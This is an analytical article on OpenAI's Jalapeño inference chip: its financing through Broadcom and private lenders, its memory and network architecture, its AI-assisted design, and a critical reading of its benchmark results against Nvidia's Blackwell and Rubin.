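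The same report gives the best available estimate of the chips' cost. Chip production alone could cost up to $180 billion for the whole project, code-named "Nexus", or $18 billion per gigawatt. The first phase works out at about $14 billion per gigawatt. Huang's estimate implies at least $25 billion per gigawatt for Nvidia's products, but that is a selling price and may cover more equipment, so the saving is probably smaller than the difference between the figures.

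### Money from private lenders

On 8 May, a day after The Information's story, Bloomberg's *Apollo, Blackstone Weigh $35 Billion Financing for Broadcom* (2026) reported that Broadcom was also talking about outside financing with private credit lenders, investment firms that lend directly to companies in place of banks.

Those talks produced a deal a month later. On 9 June Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone announced a platform to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing through 2028 for AI labs "including Anthropic and OpenAI", according to Apollo (2026). The first $35 billion was for more than a gigawatt of capacity for Anthropic. OpenAI's inclusion shows that Broadcom wanted to use the platform for OpenAI's chips too, but the partners announced no sum or date for them.

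Anthropic's deal also shows why Broadcom wanted Microsoft involved. It included a backstop, a promise by another party to cover losses if the borrower cannot pay. The Next Web's *Broadcom seeks more than $60bn in debt to fund AI chips* reports that the backstop let the senior portions of the debt, which are repaid first, get investment-grade ratings and therefore lower interest rates. A purchase commitment from Microsoft would have a similar effect on the debt for OpenAI's chips.

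In August, Bloomberg's sources said Broadcom was seeking up to $100 billion more for Anthropic and unnamed "other companies". SiliconANGLE's *Broadcom reportedly seeking up to $100B in debt financing* (2026) suggested these might include OpenAI, but this was the site's own guess.

In October, *Broadcom, Oracle and SpaceX Seek Tens of Billions in Private Credit* (Scott, 2026) reported that Broadcom had spent recent weeks trying to arrange more than $50 billion for the chip it was developing with OpenAI. That is almost three times the $18 billion in the May report, but OpenAI had not necessarily increased its order. The $18 billion was for producing chips, while the new loan might also pay for racks and networking. Anthropic's first deal came to at most $35 billion per gigawatt. At that price, $50 billion would buy at least 1.4 gigawatts, close to the 1.3 gigawatts in OpenAI's first phase.

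### A data center leased from SB Energy

The data center is a separate expense, and OpenAI may rent it. On 1 December 2026, The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips in SB Energy* reported that OpenAI was discussing putting about 300 megawatts of Jalapeño chips in a data center it would lease from SB Energy. SoftBank owns most of SB Energy and is a major investor in OpenAI. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its Custom Jalapeno Chips*, Reuters repeated the report in *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips* (2026) but could not immediately verify it.

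Faisal adds that the talks concerned a 1.2-gigawatt site near Austin, Texas, with two planned buildings of about 300 and 450 megawatts. The site is probably the Milam County campus that OpenAI had already chosen SB Energy to build and operate. The smaller building's 300 megawatts would be a little under a quarter of the first phase, or 3% of the 10 gigawatts.

SB Energy would borrow the money for construction and OpenAI would pay rent, according to *OpenAI计划打造定制芯片数据中心 已与软银旗下SB Energy开始洽谈* (2026), by the Chinese financial news service 财联社. The service suggested that this might ease investors' worries about OpenAI, which was expected to lose $45 billion in 2026, according to press reports, up from an earlier forecast of $25 billion. The arrangement is somewhat circular because OpenAI has also invested in SB Energy.

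SB Energy was seeking a loan of several billion dollars, and one person familiar with the talks put the interest rate in the high teens, according to 新浪财经's *OpenAI 商谈将其"Jalapeño"AI 芯片部署至* (2026). Another person said the rate was not final. At 18%, SB Energy would owe $180 million a year in interest on each $1 billion borrowed. It would presumably need to recover that through the rent, so OpenAI would bear much of the loan's cost without taking on the debt itself.

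One of the sources told The Information that SB Energy's project was not the only one under discussion. The companies had not announced a lease by 2 December, and it was unclear who would own the chips in the building.

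## How the first chip, Jalapeño, is designed

OpenAI designed Jalapeño mainly to cut the time that the chip's cores spend waiting for data. Three of its engineers, Richard Ho, Ravi Narayanaswami and Chris Leary, presented the design at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026. According to ServeTheHome, they judged it by how long a user waits for the last token of an answer and how many tokens the system produces per joule. Improving one usually worsens the other, because processing more users in a batch saves energy per token but makes each user wait longer for each token.

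### Why the cores wait

Memory bandwidth limits how fast a system can generate text, but current systems run far below that limit. A rack of 128 Jalapeños can read almost two petabytes (2,000 trillion bytes) a second. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about half a terabyte at four bits each, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*, so the rack could in principle read the whole model nearly 4,000 times a second. OpenAI gave a more cautious ceiling of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens a second for one user and acknowledged that the real system falls well short of that. Most systems on Nvidia's B300 and similar hardware reach only 100 to 200 tokens a second, according to *重新设计推理芯片* (2026) by the pseudonymous engineer zartbot.

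A GPU compensates for slow memory by switching between groups of threads, so that one group computes while another waits for data. This works well when the chip has a large batch to process, but with only a few users there may be no other group ready to run. Then neither the multipliers nor the memory connections are fully busy. The roofline model doesn't cover this state, so zartbot adds it as a third case.

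Some of the waiting comes from the large cache that all of a GPU's cores share. Any core can reach any address in it, which makes the GPU easier to program, but data has to travel farther as chips get bigger. Nvidia has split this cache into partitions since its Ampere generation. According to zartbot's figures, crossing between partitions adds about 200 clock cycles on Hopper and nearly 400 on Blackwell. GPU cores also run independently, so when all of them must finish a step before any can start the next, the hardware has to check that each one has finished.

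Each of these delays lasts a fraction of a microsecond, but there are many. If a model with 60 layers writes 700 tokens a second, the cores have about 24 microseconds per layer to fetch weights, multiply and exchange results.

### Reading the prompt

In prefill, the chip multiplies the numbers that represent the prompt by the model's weights, using systolic arrays, which are grids of multipliers that pass data to their neighbors. TechInsights (2026), a chip analysis firm, concludes from OpenAI's patents that Jalapeño's arrays hold the weights in place while the prompt's data moves through them. This saves energy because the chip doesn't have to fetch the same weights repeatedly. Google's TPU has a similar design.

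Jalapeño's arrays can handle smaller matrices than the TPU's. A large array wastes much of its capacity when a matrix does not fit it. For example, a matrix 300 columns wide needs two passes through an array 256 columns wide, and the second pass uses only 44 of the columns, so 41% of the capacity is wasted. An array 64 columns wide needs five passes but wastes only about 6%. According to Shan and colleagues, this should make Jalapeño less sensitive to a model's exact dimensions and to batch size. The usual drawback of small arrays is that each number fetched is used in fewer multiplications, so more of the chip's area and energy goes to moving data.

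The arrays sit on a single compute die, which TSMC makes on its N3P process. The B0 revision can reach about 13.4 petaflops (13,400 trillion operations a second) in MXFP4, a format that stores each number in four bits and gives each small block of numbers a shared scale factor. One of the two compute dies in Nvidia's Rubin reaches 17.5 petaflops in a similar format, but Nvidia rates that die at 900 to 1,150 watts, depending on the power setting, while Jalapeño is rated at 700. Jalapeño therefore performs about as many operations per watt as the Rubin die at its lower setting, and about a quarter more than the Rubin die at its higher one.

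The four-bit format, MXFP4, is less precise than the eight-bit version, MXFP8, and Tom's Hardware doubts that MXFP4 is precise enough for training. In MXFP8, Jalapeño's peak falls to 3.4 petaflops. The samples in OpenAI's labs ran at 1.70 gigahertz, and the company's engineers said they planned to raise this to 1.80.

Prefill can use nearly all of this arithmetic capacity. To keep its multipliers busy, Jalapeño has to perform about 870 operations for each byte it fetches from memory. A byte holds two four-bit weights, and each weight takes two operations per token, so an 8,000-token prompt provides 32,000 operations per byte.

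The compute die is about as large as a chipmaking machine can print in one exposure, an area called the reticle limit. Splitting the design over two smaller dies would have added a delay whenever data crossed between them. Shilov links the single large die to OpenAI's aim of combining high throughput with low latency. A larger die is more likely to contain a manufacturing defect, so OpenAI designed the chip to be usable even with a few faulty cores or memory channels.

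### Storing the conversation

As the chip processes the prompt, it builds the KV cache and stores it close to the cores that will use it. The chip has 64 core slices, each paired with its own slice of high-bandwidth memory, about 3.4 gigabytes in size. A core can read its own memory slice quickly and with a predictable delay, without going through a large shared cache. According to zartbot, Jalapeño has no such cache.

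Leaving out the shared cache removes the long trips across the chip and the queues that form when many cores access the same memory at once. Shan and colleagues think the simpler memory system also saves a lot of power. But the software has to place every weight and every piece of the cache. Careless placement slows a GPU somewhat, and it could slow Jalapeño much more, because data in the wrong slice has to travel over a slower general-purpose network.

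The arrangement suits language models because programmers know in advance which weights each layer will use and when the cores will have to combine their results. Programs that access memory less predictably would benefit less, but Jalapeño can still run them. OpenAI's engineers showed it running the video game *Doom* at 36 frames per second.

### Writing the answer

During decode, the chip reads the weights and the KV cache for each new token, so memory bandwidth matters most. Jalapeño has 216 gigabytes of HBM4, which delivers 15.4 terabytes a second. Shan and colleagues calculate that each memory pin carries 10 gigabits a second, slightly more than the 9.6 in Nvidia's Rubin. At that rate, one stack supplies about 2.56 terabytes a second, so the package probably contains six stacks of 36 gigabytes each.

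A whole Rubin package has more bandwidth than Jalapeño, at 22 terabytes a second, but uses much more power. Jalapeño has about 22 gigabytes a second of bandwidth per watt of rated power, while Rubin has about 12 in its 1,800-watt configuration. To achieve this, OpenAI chose the newest and scarcest type of memory, while many other inference chips use cheaper types.

Even with this memory, the multipliers are mostly idle when the chip serves one user, because decoding with four-bit weights provides only four operations per byte of weights read. Even without counting KV caches, more than 200 users would have to share each fetch of the weights before arithmetic became the limit.

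The cores also have to combine their work. When 64 slices each multiply part of a matrix, the chip must add up the partial results before the next layer can start. In decode, it does this for every layer of every token. Jalapeño has a separate "collective" network for these exchanges, with high bandwidth and low latency. The messages are small, so latency matters more than bandwidth. A second, general network handles everything else, including traffic to other chips. The collective network can carry only a few patterns of communication, and it presumably requires extra wiring on a die that is already full-sized.

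Jalapeño's cores are also unusual in that they have an ordinary first-level cache and execute instructions out of order, as a laptop processor does. If one instruction is waiting for data, the core runs a later one that is ready. In most accelerators, software explicitly fills a small working memory, and a core waits at a barrier until the data has arrived. Jalapeño's design avoids many of these fixed waits.

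It works only if the data usually arrives in time, which requires good prefetching (fetching data before an instruction needs it). TechInsights points out that explicit transfers are more predictable than prefetching. A mistimed prefetch stalls the core, and engineers may struggle to work out why. To address this, OpenAI has its Codex coding agent search for programs that prefetch well, so the hardware design depends partly on AI-written software.

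### Why prefill and decode share the same chips

Prefill needs arithmetic and decode needs bandwidth, so many operators now run them on separate groups of chips. They can then tune each group for one job or even buy different hardware for each, such as prefill chips without expensive HBM. Shan and colleagues note that Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs gain a lot from the separation even when both groups contain identical chips, and they were surprised that OpenAI had not adopted it.

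OpenAI's main objection is that the balance between the two jobs keeps changing. Suppose an operator has 100 chips and assigns half to each job. If traffic shifts so that decode makes up three quarters of the work, the decode group reaches capacity when the operator is serving only about 67 chips' worth of requests. The other 33 chips are idle but still use power for their memory and network connections. The balance changes during the day as people send longer prompts or ask for longer answers. It has also changed over the years, as chatbots gave way to reasoning models and then to agents.

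Separation also means sending the KV cache over the network. One Jalapeño connects to other racks at 200 gigabytes a second, so sending the 42.9-gigabyte cache of a long Llama 3 70B conversation would take about 0.2 seconds. Operators can shorten this by sending parts of the cache over many links at once, but the transfer still uses energy and can fail. According to zartbot, one commercial service cut the wait for the first token by 40% by replacing the protocol that carried the data between the groups.

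Many systems add another phase, speculative decoding, in which a small draft model guesses several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. In OpenAI's example, seven quick runs of the draft model and one pass of the large model produce up to eight tokens. The two models have to exchange guesses constantly, so putting them on different chips could waste the time that drafting saves. OpenAI's slides divided a request into prefill, drafting, and a combined phase of decoding and checking. zartbot objects that ordinary decoding and checking should be counted separately, because checking eight tokens at once does about eight times as much arithmetic for each weight fetched. This correction helps OpenAI's case, since a fourth kind of work would make a fixed division of chips even harder to get right.

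Jalapeño therefore handles every phase on one chip and turns off the blocks that a phase does not need. As a result, OpenAI pays for HBM4 that prefill barely uses and multipliers that decode barely uses. Shan and colleagues concede that separate chips for each phase can still be the better choice when demand is large, stable and predictable. OpenAI's demand is large, and a big fleet's traffic is easier to forecast than a small one's.

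OpenAI's argument is much stronger against buying different chips for prefill and decode than against dividing identical chips between the two phases. An operator can reassign identical chips in software when traffic changes, but it can't turn a prefill chip into a decode chip. OpenAI could therefore still separate the phases on Jalapeño later if its traffic became steadier.

### The rack and the network

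A Jalapeño system takes up two racks side by side. One rack holds 128 accelerators in 16 trays of eight. The other holds 16 trays with two AMD server CPUs each, which prepare the work and send it to the accelerators over cables. OpenAI's engineers named the accelerator trays Vindaloo, the CPU trays Katsu and the network switches Chana.

The chips' ratings add up to 90 of the accelerator rack's 130 kilowatts, so the rest presumably goes to switches, cooling inside the rack and losses in power conversion. According to Shan and colleagues, the processor rack uses about 31 kilowatts, but OpenAI provisions 50 for it. A data center that reserved the full amount would need 180 kilowatts for each pair of racks, instead of the roughly 160 that the pair draws.

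Each accelerator has 600 gigabytes a second of bandwidth for traffic within its rack. Six Broadcom Tomahawk 6 switches connect the rack's 128 accelerators, so data passes through only one switch between any two of them. Each accelerator has another 200 gigabytes a second for traffic to other racks, and one network can connect up to 16 racks, or 2,048 accelerators.

| | One chip | One rack | 16 racks |
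|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 1 | 128 | 2,048 |
| Peak MXFP4 arithmetic | 13.4 petaflops | 1.7 exaflops | 27 exaflops |
| HBM4 capacity | 216 GiB | 27 TiB | 432 TiB |
| Memory bandwidth | 15.4 TB/s | 2.0 PB/s | 32 PB/s |
| Network bandwidth per chip | Not applicable | 600 GB/s | 200 GB/s between racks |

The two speeds suit two ways of dividing a model among chips. In tensor parallelism, several chips share each matrix and have to combine their results in every layer, so OpenAI keeps this traffic on the faster connections. In expert parallelism, different chips hold different "experts", sections of the model that each process only some of the tokens, and the network sends each token to the chips that hold its experts. The slower connections are fast enough for this traffic.

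OpenAI used Ethernet both within and between racks, as it said in 2025 it would. Within the rack, signals travel through 8,192 pairs of copper wires. Between racks, they travel over optical fiber, probably through optical switches that redirect the light without converting it to electricity.

A network this large would let a model run across more racks, providing more bandwidth for reading its weights and more room for long conversations. Storing the weights would not require so many racks, since even a model with 20 trillion parameters would need only about 10 terabytes for its four-bit weights and would fit in one. Shan and colleagues estimate that the network accounts for only about 10% of the whole system's cost, and they see it as an inexpensive way to prepare for much larger models or for prompts of two to four million tokens.

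### Nine months or sixteen

OpenAI said in June that it believed Jalapeño's nine-month development was "the fastest ASIC development cycle ever achieved" for advanced, high-performance chips. The nine months start with the first RTL code, while SemiAnalysis's figure of 16 months starts with the first hiring. Ben Lorica mentioned a third figure, 19 months, when interviewing Richard Ho. An introduction to the episode on Lorica's site makes a narrower claim than OpenAI's, saying that AI helped compress "parts of the development cycle" to nine months.

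Lorica did not explain the 19-month figure, but 19 months before the tape-out was April 2024, about when OpenAI started working with Broadcom. Even SemiAnalysis's count understates the time OpenAI took if it is meant to include all the hiring, because Ho had joined by early 2024.

HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip To Bring The Heat* compares OpenAI's nine months with the two to three years that a high-performance chip usually takes from concept to tape-out. That comparison is unfair because the nine months leave out the concept stage. OpenAI dates its concept to late 2024, so the comparable figure is about a year, or 16 months if the count starts with SemiAnalysis's date. This is still only a third to two thirds of the usual time, but outsiders can't check whether the design was the fastest ever, because chip companies rarely publish the date of their first RTL.

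The schedule alone can't show how much AI contributed, because nobody has designed the same chip without AI for comparison. Shan and colleagues take the schedule as evidence that AI speeds up chip design, but there are other good explanations. Some of the engineers had already built several generations of TPUs, OpenAI spent heavily, and Broadcom did the physical implementation. The team also had no older chips or customers' programs to stay compatible with.

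### What AI models did in the design

The evidence is better for individual circuits. At Hot Chips, OpenAI said AI had reduced the area of Jalapeño's matrix units by 10% and its vector units, which do simpler arithmetic on lists of numbers, by 8%. Smaller circuits leave room for more on a die of fixed size. OpenAI also said the revised circuits were faster and used less power, but did not give the exact voltage and temperature used for the comparison.

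Jalapeño's engineers wrote parts of the chip in XLS, an open-source hardware language that is closer to ordinary programming than standard RTL is. They could quickly test changes proposed by an AI model and measure the results. According to ServeTheHome, they were still making major changes on the day they froze the RTL.

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published a more detailed account, *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*. OpenAI began using GPT-4o on Jalapeño in early 2025, according to the Chinese news report *AI开始优化自己的“大脑* (凤凰网, 2026). One redesigned multiplier took up about 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. A redesigned adder was also about 15% smaller and as fast as before.

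The November account gives an area saving of about 13% for the vector units, up from 8% in August, and still about 10% for the matrix units. The two vector figures may not be comparable, because the newer one counts only standard cells and the older one may have included memory and wiring that the AI did not change. The saving for the whole chip is smaller. If the matrix units occupied 30% of the die, making them 10% smaller would free up 3% of it.

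OpenAI says that tests on the finished silicon confirmed the improvements. Those tests can show that the new circuits work, but not how much area they saved, because no one manufactured the original versions. The saving comes from comparing the two designs in software, which is a normal way to measure it, but its size depends on how good the human design was.

OpenAI's work with AMD is a harder test, since AMD's engineers had already optimized their designs heavily. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's models improved important blocks of AMD's flagship GPU by up to 14% on a combined measure of power, performance and area. OpenAI says this took less than five months and would normally have taken about a year. AMD put some of the changes into a chip it recently sent for manufacture, which suggests its engineers found them useful. However, AMD used the models available in 2026, while Jalapeño's engineers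 had only GPT-4o and its early successors, so AI probably explains less of Jalapeño's speed than the AMD results might suggest.

### How AI writes the chip's software

AI's role in programming Jalapeño is larger. A chip runs a model by executing kernels, small programs for operations such as attention, in which the model reads its KV cache. Some of Jalapeño's kernels are about 3,000 lines long and control the hardware in detail. OpenAI's engineers write them in Gluon, the company's own language, which lets them specify what each core does and where each piece of data is stored.

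According to OpenAI, AI-written versions of some attention and mixture-of-experts kernels for one model, GPT-OSS, ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as versions by human experts. If those kernels took half of the model's running time, making them 1.8 times as fast would speed up the whole model by only about 29%. The human versions may not have been very polished, because engineers had been working with the chip in their lab for only a few months.

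Within two months, Codex also helped the team get three open-weight models running well, GPT-OSS and two from other developers, although none was in the original production plan for Jalapeño. One of them, DeepSeek R1, uses a form of attention for which OpenAI had no kernels. Shan and colleagues say Codex wrote them without help from OpenAI's kernel engineers. They also report that throughput more than doubled at some settings in less than two weeks. To avoid trying every idea on a real chip, the team uses a simulator called "chilisim", whose predictions are within 5% of measured performance.

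Analysts disagree about how finished the software is. Shan and colleagues call it "already proven", while TechInsights considers its maturity a weak point. TechInsights is probably closer to the truth, because OpenAI said in August that it was still "maturing the software" and validating more models. Each new family of models also needs new kernels. Outside developers do much of this work for Nvidia's chips, but Jalapeño is not for sale, so OpenAI has to do it itself, using its AI models.

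### What probably carries over to Gen 2

OpenAI has said little about Gen 2 except that it should deliver better performance per watt, so the features it will share with Jalapeño can only be inferred. Gen 2 will probably keep the pairing of cores with their own memory and the separate network for combining results, because Jalapeño's efficiency is based on them and OpenAI's kernels depend on them. OpenAI's engineers also had little time to find reasons to start over, since Gen 2 was already well under way in August, when they had been testing working Jalapeños for only a few months.

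Gen 2 will probably also run prefill and decode on the same chip, since OpenAI expects its workload to keep changing. The large network seems likely to stay too, but the number of chips per rack could easily change with each chip's power.

Software limits OpenAI's freedom to change the hardware less than it would at another company. If Codex can write good kernels for an unfamiliar model in weeks, it could probably rewrite them for a different chip architecture too.

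The manufacturing process, memory type and die layout are the features most likely to change. XLS could make a new process easier to adopt, because its compiler can redivide a circuit into clock cycles to suit faster or slower transistors. Engineers would still have to redo the physical design from scratch.

An OpenAI patent application published in April 2026 gives one hint about the memory. It describes small bridge chips that would let a processor use HBM stacks beyond the usual limit of about 6 millimeters, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's hilarious new patent diagrams have HBM stacked up like rice cakes*. This would make room for more stacks around each processor. But companies patent many ideas they never build, and nothing in the application ties it to Gen 2.

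## How Jalapeño performed in laboratory tests

OpenAI published its first measurements of Jalapeño on 25 August 2026. At peak throughput on three open models, the chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's GB200 and GB300, and it answered a single user much faster. Both Nvidia chips belong to the Blackwell generation, which the company was already replacing with Rubin. Jalapeño's lead over Blackwell looks solid for the kind of request OpenAI tested. There is less evidence of a lead over Rubin, in long agent sessions or on cost.

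### How the test worked

OpenAI used InferenceX, a public benchmark from SemiAnalysis that measures how a system serves requests from start to finish. Peter Hoeschele, an OpenAI infrastructure executive, had endorsed the benchmark in a SemiAnalysis article when it was called InferenceMAX. OpenAI chose the 8k/1k setting, in which each conversation ends after one prompt of about 8,000 tokens and one answer of about 1,000.

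The benchmark repeats this with different numbers of simultaneous users, because serving more users at once raises total throughput but slows each user's answer. The best throughput at each speed forms a curve called the Pareto frontier. A chip can do well at one end of the curve and badly at the other.

The engineers ran the tests on A0 chips. SemiAnalysis staff watched InferenceX runs in OpenAI's lab, but Shan and colleagues write that OpenAI supplied all the numbers and that they did not run the full suite. Peddie concludes in *OpenAI's Jalapeño* that the efficiency figures "hold up under independent testing", which overstates what SemiAnalysis did. The results are very unlikely to be invented, because there were witnesses, but OpenAI picked the models and the settings.

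SemiAnalysis also checked the accuracy of the models' answers, since a system can gain speed by calculating less precisely. On GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems, all three models scored about the same on Jalapeño as on Nvidia's chips. GSM8K is easy for current models, so it would reveal a large loss of accuracy but might miss a small one.

### The results against Blackwell

Each cell of the table lists Jalapeño's figure first and Nvidia's second. All the figures come from OpenAI, which divided throughput by each chip's rated power.

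| Model | Nvidia system | Peak throughput per kilowatt (tokens/s) | Shortest end-to-end latency | Fastest speed for one user (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 85,448 vs 44,960 (1.9 times higher) | 1.03 s vs 1.80 s (1.7 times lower) | 1,459 vs 535 (2.7 times higher) |
| DeepSeek R1 670B | GB300 | 19,641 vs 11,781 (1.7 times higher) | 1.65 s vs 5.99 s (3.6 times lower) | 700 vs 169 (4.1 times higher) |
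| Kimi K2.5 1T | GB300 | 18,195 vs 11,862 (1.5 times higher) | 1.56 s vs 5.31 s (3.4 times lower) | 694 vs 182 (3.8 times higher) |

The throughput figures are in "mixed" tokens, which apparently means prompt and answer tokens together, so only about one in nine is a token the user reads. End-to-end latency is the time from sending the request to receiving the last token.

On every model, Jalapeño's lead in latency is smaller than its lead in writing speed, probably because latency also includes the time spent reading the prompt, which faster writing doesn't reduce. On GPT-OSS, writing 1,000 tokens at Jalapeño's top speed takes about 0.69 seconds, which leaves about a third of a second for the prompt and other overhead.

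Memory bandwidth explains some of Jalapeño's single-user speed. According to Tom's Hardware, Jalapeño has 15.4 terabytes a second of bandwidth, and a rack of 72 GB300s has 576, or 8 per chip. Jalapeño therefore has slightly less than twice the bandwidth per chip, but it was about four times as fast on DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5. The rest of the speedup presumably comes from the design's shorter waits for data, and perhaps from spreading the model over more chips. In the eight days before SemiAnalysis published its article, or shortly before that, OpenAI's engineers went from splitting a large model over 8 chips to 32.

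The GPT-OSS row compares Jalapeño with a weaker chip than the other two rows do. OpenAI used the older GB200 there and published no GB300 figure, as TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* points out. The 1.9 figure therefore probably slightly overstates Jalapeño's advantage, and the 1.5 and 1.7 figures are better guides.

### Per kilowatt or per chip

OpenAI's efficiency figures are throughput per kilowatt of rated power. Jalapeño is rated at 700 watts, the GB200 at 1,200 and the GB300 at 1,400. Multiplying each figure by the chip's rated power in kilowatts gives the throughput of one package. For DeepSeek R1, that is about 13,700 tokens a second for Jalapeño (19,641 × 0.7) and about 16,500 for the GB300 (11,781 × 1.4).

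| Model | One Jalapeño (tokens/s) | One Nvidia package (tokens/s) | Jalapeño's share of Nvidia's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 59,800 | 54,000 (GB200) | 1.11 |
| DeepSeek R1 670B | 13,700 | 16,500 (GB300) | 0.83 |
| Kimi K2.5 1T | 12,700 | 16,600 (GB300) | 0.77 |

Chip for chip, the GB300 therefore outperforms Jalapeño when serving many users, by 20% on DeepSeek R1 and 30% on Kimi K2.5. TechRadar gives a slightly lower range of 20–25%. The GB300's lead fits the specifications, because large batches are limited mainly by arithmetic speed, and the GB300 can perform 15 petaflops in a four-bit format, while even the revised Jalapeño reaches only 13.4.

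OpenAI compares the chips by throughput per watt, which matters to operators with a fixed power supply. With 100 kilowatts for accelerators, an operator could run 142 Jalapeños at 700 watts each or 71 GB300s at 1,400 watts each. On DeepSeek R1, the Jalapeños would process about 1.95 million tokens a second and the GB300s about 1.17 million. TechRadar calls OpenAI's choice of measure a degree of cherry-picking, but Nvidia uses the same measure for its own chips. Nvidia writes in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (2026) that throughput per megawatt "determines AI factory revenue" wherever power is the constraint.

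The per-chip figure would matter more if OpenAI were short of something else, such as factory capacity or memory. Jalapeño has 216 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory and the GB300 has 288. Per gigabyte, Jalapeño's throughput is about 11% higher on DeepSeek R1 and 2% higher on Kimi K2.5, so if memory were the only limit, choosing Jalapeño would raise output only by those amounts.

Rated power is also only a stand-in for the electricity a chip uses. OpenAI measured Jalapeño at 550 watts or less in sustained use on these workloads, and 550 watts is 79% of its rating. It did not publish a measured figure for Nvidia's chips, so the comparison can't be redone with measured power for both. If the GB300 also drew 79% of its rating, the comparison would not change. To match Jalapeño at 550 watts, the GB300 would have to draw only about 660 watts on DeepSeek R1 or 720 on Kimi K2.5, around half its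 rating. That seems very unlikely for a chip working at peak throughput.

Jalapeño compares less well when power is measured for the whole rack. SemiAnalysis estimates that Jalapeño's pair of racks draws 1.25 kilowatts per chip, 79% above the chip's rating. A GB300 rack has overheads too, but they are probably smaller in proportion because each package does more and has a higher rating. If the GB300 rack drew 140 kilowatts, for example, Jalapeño's lead would fall from 1.7 to about 1.3 on DeepSeek R1 and from 1.5 to about 1.2 on Kimi K2.5. The lead on DeepSeek R1 would disappear only if the GB300 rack drew less than about 108 kilowatts, and the ratings of its 72 packages alone add up to 101 kilowatts.

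Shan and colleagues made their own comparison using "all-in utility" power, which also covers the rest of the data center. They found Jalapeño ahead of Blackwell in almost all scenarios, so OpenAI's choice of rated power affects the size of the lead but not the overall result.

### Where "104 times" comes from

OpenAI also compared throughput per kilowatt at the fastest speed each Nvidia system could offer one user, which it labeled the "previous TBT" (time between tokens). At that speed, it reported that Jalapeño had 53.7 times the GB200's throughput per kilowatt on GPT-OSS. Against the GB300, the ratio was 104.3 on DeepSeek R1 and 56.1 on Kimi K2.5.

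In the DeepSeek comparison, Jalapeño processes 12,258 tokens a second per kilowatt and the GB300 system processes 118, when each user receives 169 tokens a second. At that speed, the GB300 system takes six seconds to handle one request of about 9,000 input and output tokens, or about 1,500 tokens a second for each user. Serving one user therefore takes nearly 13 kilowatts, or about nine GB300s. On Jalapeño, one kilowatt could serve about eight users at the same speed.

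The advantage is real for a customer who wants exactly that speed, but the ratio mostly reflects how inefficient the GB300 becomes at its maximum speed. With many users, the GB300 produces 11,781 tokens a second per kilowatt, 100 times what it produces with one. The ratio would drop quickly at a slightly lower target speed, because the GB300 could then serve several users at once, and it couldn't be calculated at a slightly higher one, because the GB300 couldn't reach that speed.

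Nvidia's comparisons have the same problem. In *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) examined a claim that Rubin had 5.4 times Blackwell's performance per megawatt. The figure came from a speed of 300 tokens a second per user, at which the GB300 could barely run. At 100 tokens a second or less, Rubin's performance per megawatt was about twice Blackwell's.

A middling speed is more representative of ordinary use. At 100 tokens a second per user on Kimi K2.5, Shan and colleagues put Jalapeño's performance at more than nine times that of the next-best chip. That is far below 56 times, but far above the 1.5 times at peak throughput. Jalapeño's advantage is therefore modest for cheap bulk work and grows as users want faster answers.

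### What speculative decoding changes

In OpenAI's published comparison, Jalapeño and the Nvidia systems both produced one token at a time. Many operators of Nvidia systems use multi-token prediction, a form of speculative decoding. Leaving it out is fair as a test of hardware, but it understates the speed those operators get from Nvidia's chips.

Multi-token prediction has little effect at peak throughput. TechRadar reports that Jalapeño's lead falls to roughly 1.5 times when the GB300 uses the technique. If that figure is for DeepSeek R1, multi-token prediction raised the GB300's peak by only about a tenth. A small gain makes sense because checking drafted tokens takes extra arithmetic, and a chip processing a large batch has little spare computing capacity.

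Multi-token prediction makes a much bigger difference with few users. In the DeepSeek R1 results that Ibarra and colleagues analyzed, the GB300 could reach 300 tokens a second for one user, presumably with multi-token prediction, since OpenAI gives 169 without it. Jalapeño's 700 tokens a second is 2.3 times as fast as 300, compared with 4.1 times as fast as 169. The 104-fold ratio would shrink even more, because 169 tokens a second would no longer be the GB300's fastest and least efficient operating point.

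There may be a similar gap for GPT-OSS. Nvidia had earlier advertised 1,000 tokens a second per user on that model for its B200, another Blackwell chip. That is nearly twice the 535 in OpenAI's table, though Nvidia may have used shorter prompts as well as faster software.

Jalapeño could also use speculative decoding, and OpenAI designed it with that in mind. If it gained as much as the GB300 apparently did, its single-user speed on DeepSeek R1 would rise from 700 to about 1,240 tokens a second, but OpenAI has not published such a result. Jalapeño without the technique still seems to beat Blackwell with it, though by a smaller margin than the table suggests.

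### Rubin is the closer rival

Shan and colleagues call the comparison with Blackwell "somewhat incomplete and unfair". OpenAI published no comparison with Rubin, although Jalapeño and Rubin share a memory type and a process generation and taped out a month apart. By August, Nvidia was starting to ship Rubin systems to customers, while OpenAI had only engineering samples.

SemiAnalysis compared Jalapeño with results released in July by CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia hardware. Both tests ran DeepSeek R1 with 8k/1k requests, but CoreWeave used multi-token prediction and separate chips for prefill and decode. Jalapeño produced more output tokens per megawatt without either technique.

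The Rubin figures were weak evidence, though, because they came from a pre-production rack and SemiAnalysis had not verified them. Rubin's software was also new, and Nvidia's software tends to improve a lot after launch. Nvidia says updates raised the GB300's throughput on one DeepSeek R1 test by up to 2.7 times in six months, according to StorageReview. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that both systems are immature and expect both to get faster, though they think OpenAI's software has progressed more quickly than Nvidia's. They defend the comparison by saying the July results were the best public figures for Rubin.

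The evidence that Jalapeño beats Rubin is strongest at high speeds per user. At low speeds per user and high volume, two rough cross-checks give different answers. Ibarra and colleagues found that Rubin had about twice the GB300's throughput per megawatt in that range, compared with 1.5 to 1.7 times for Jalapeño, which would put Rubin slightly ahead.

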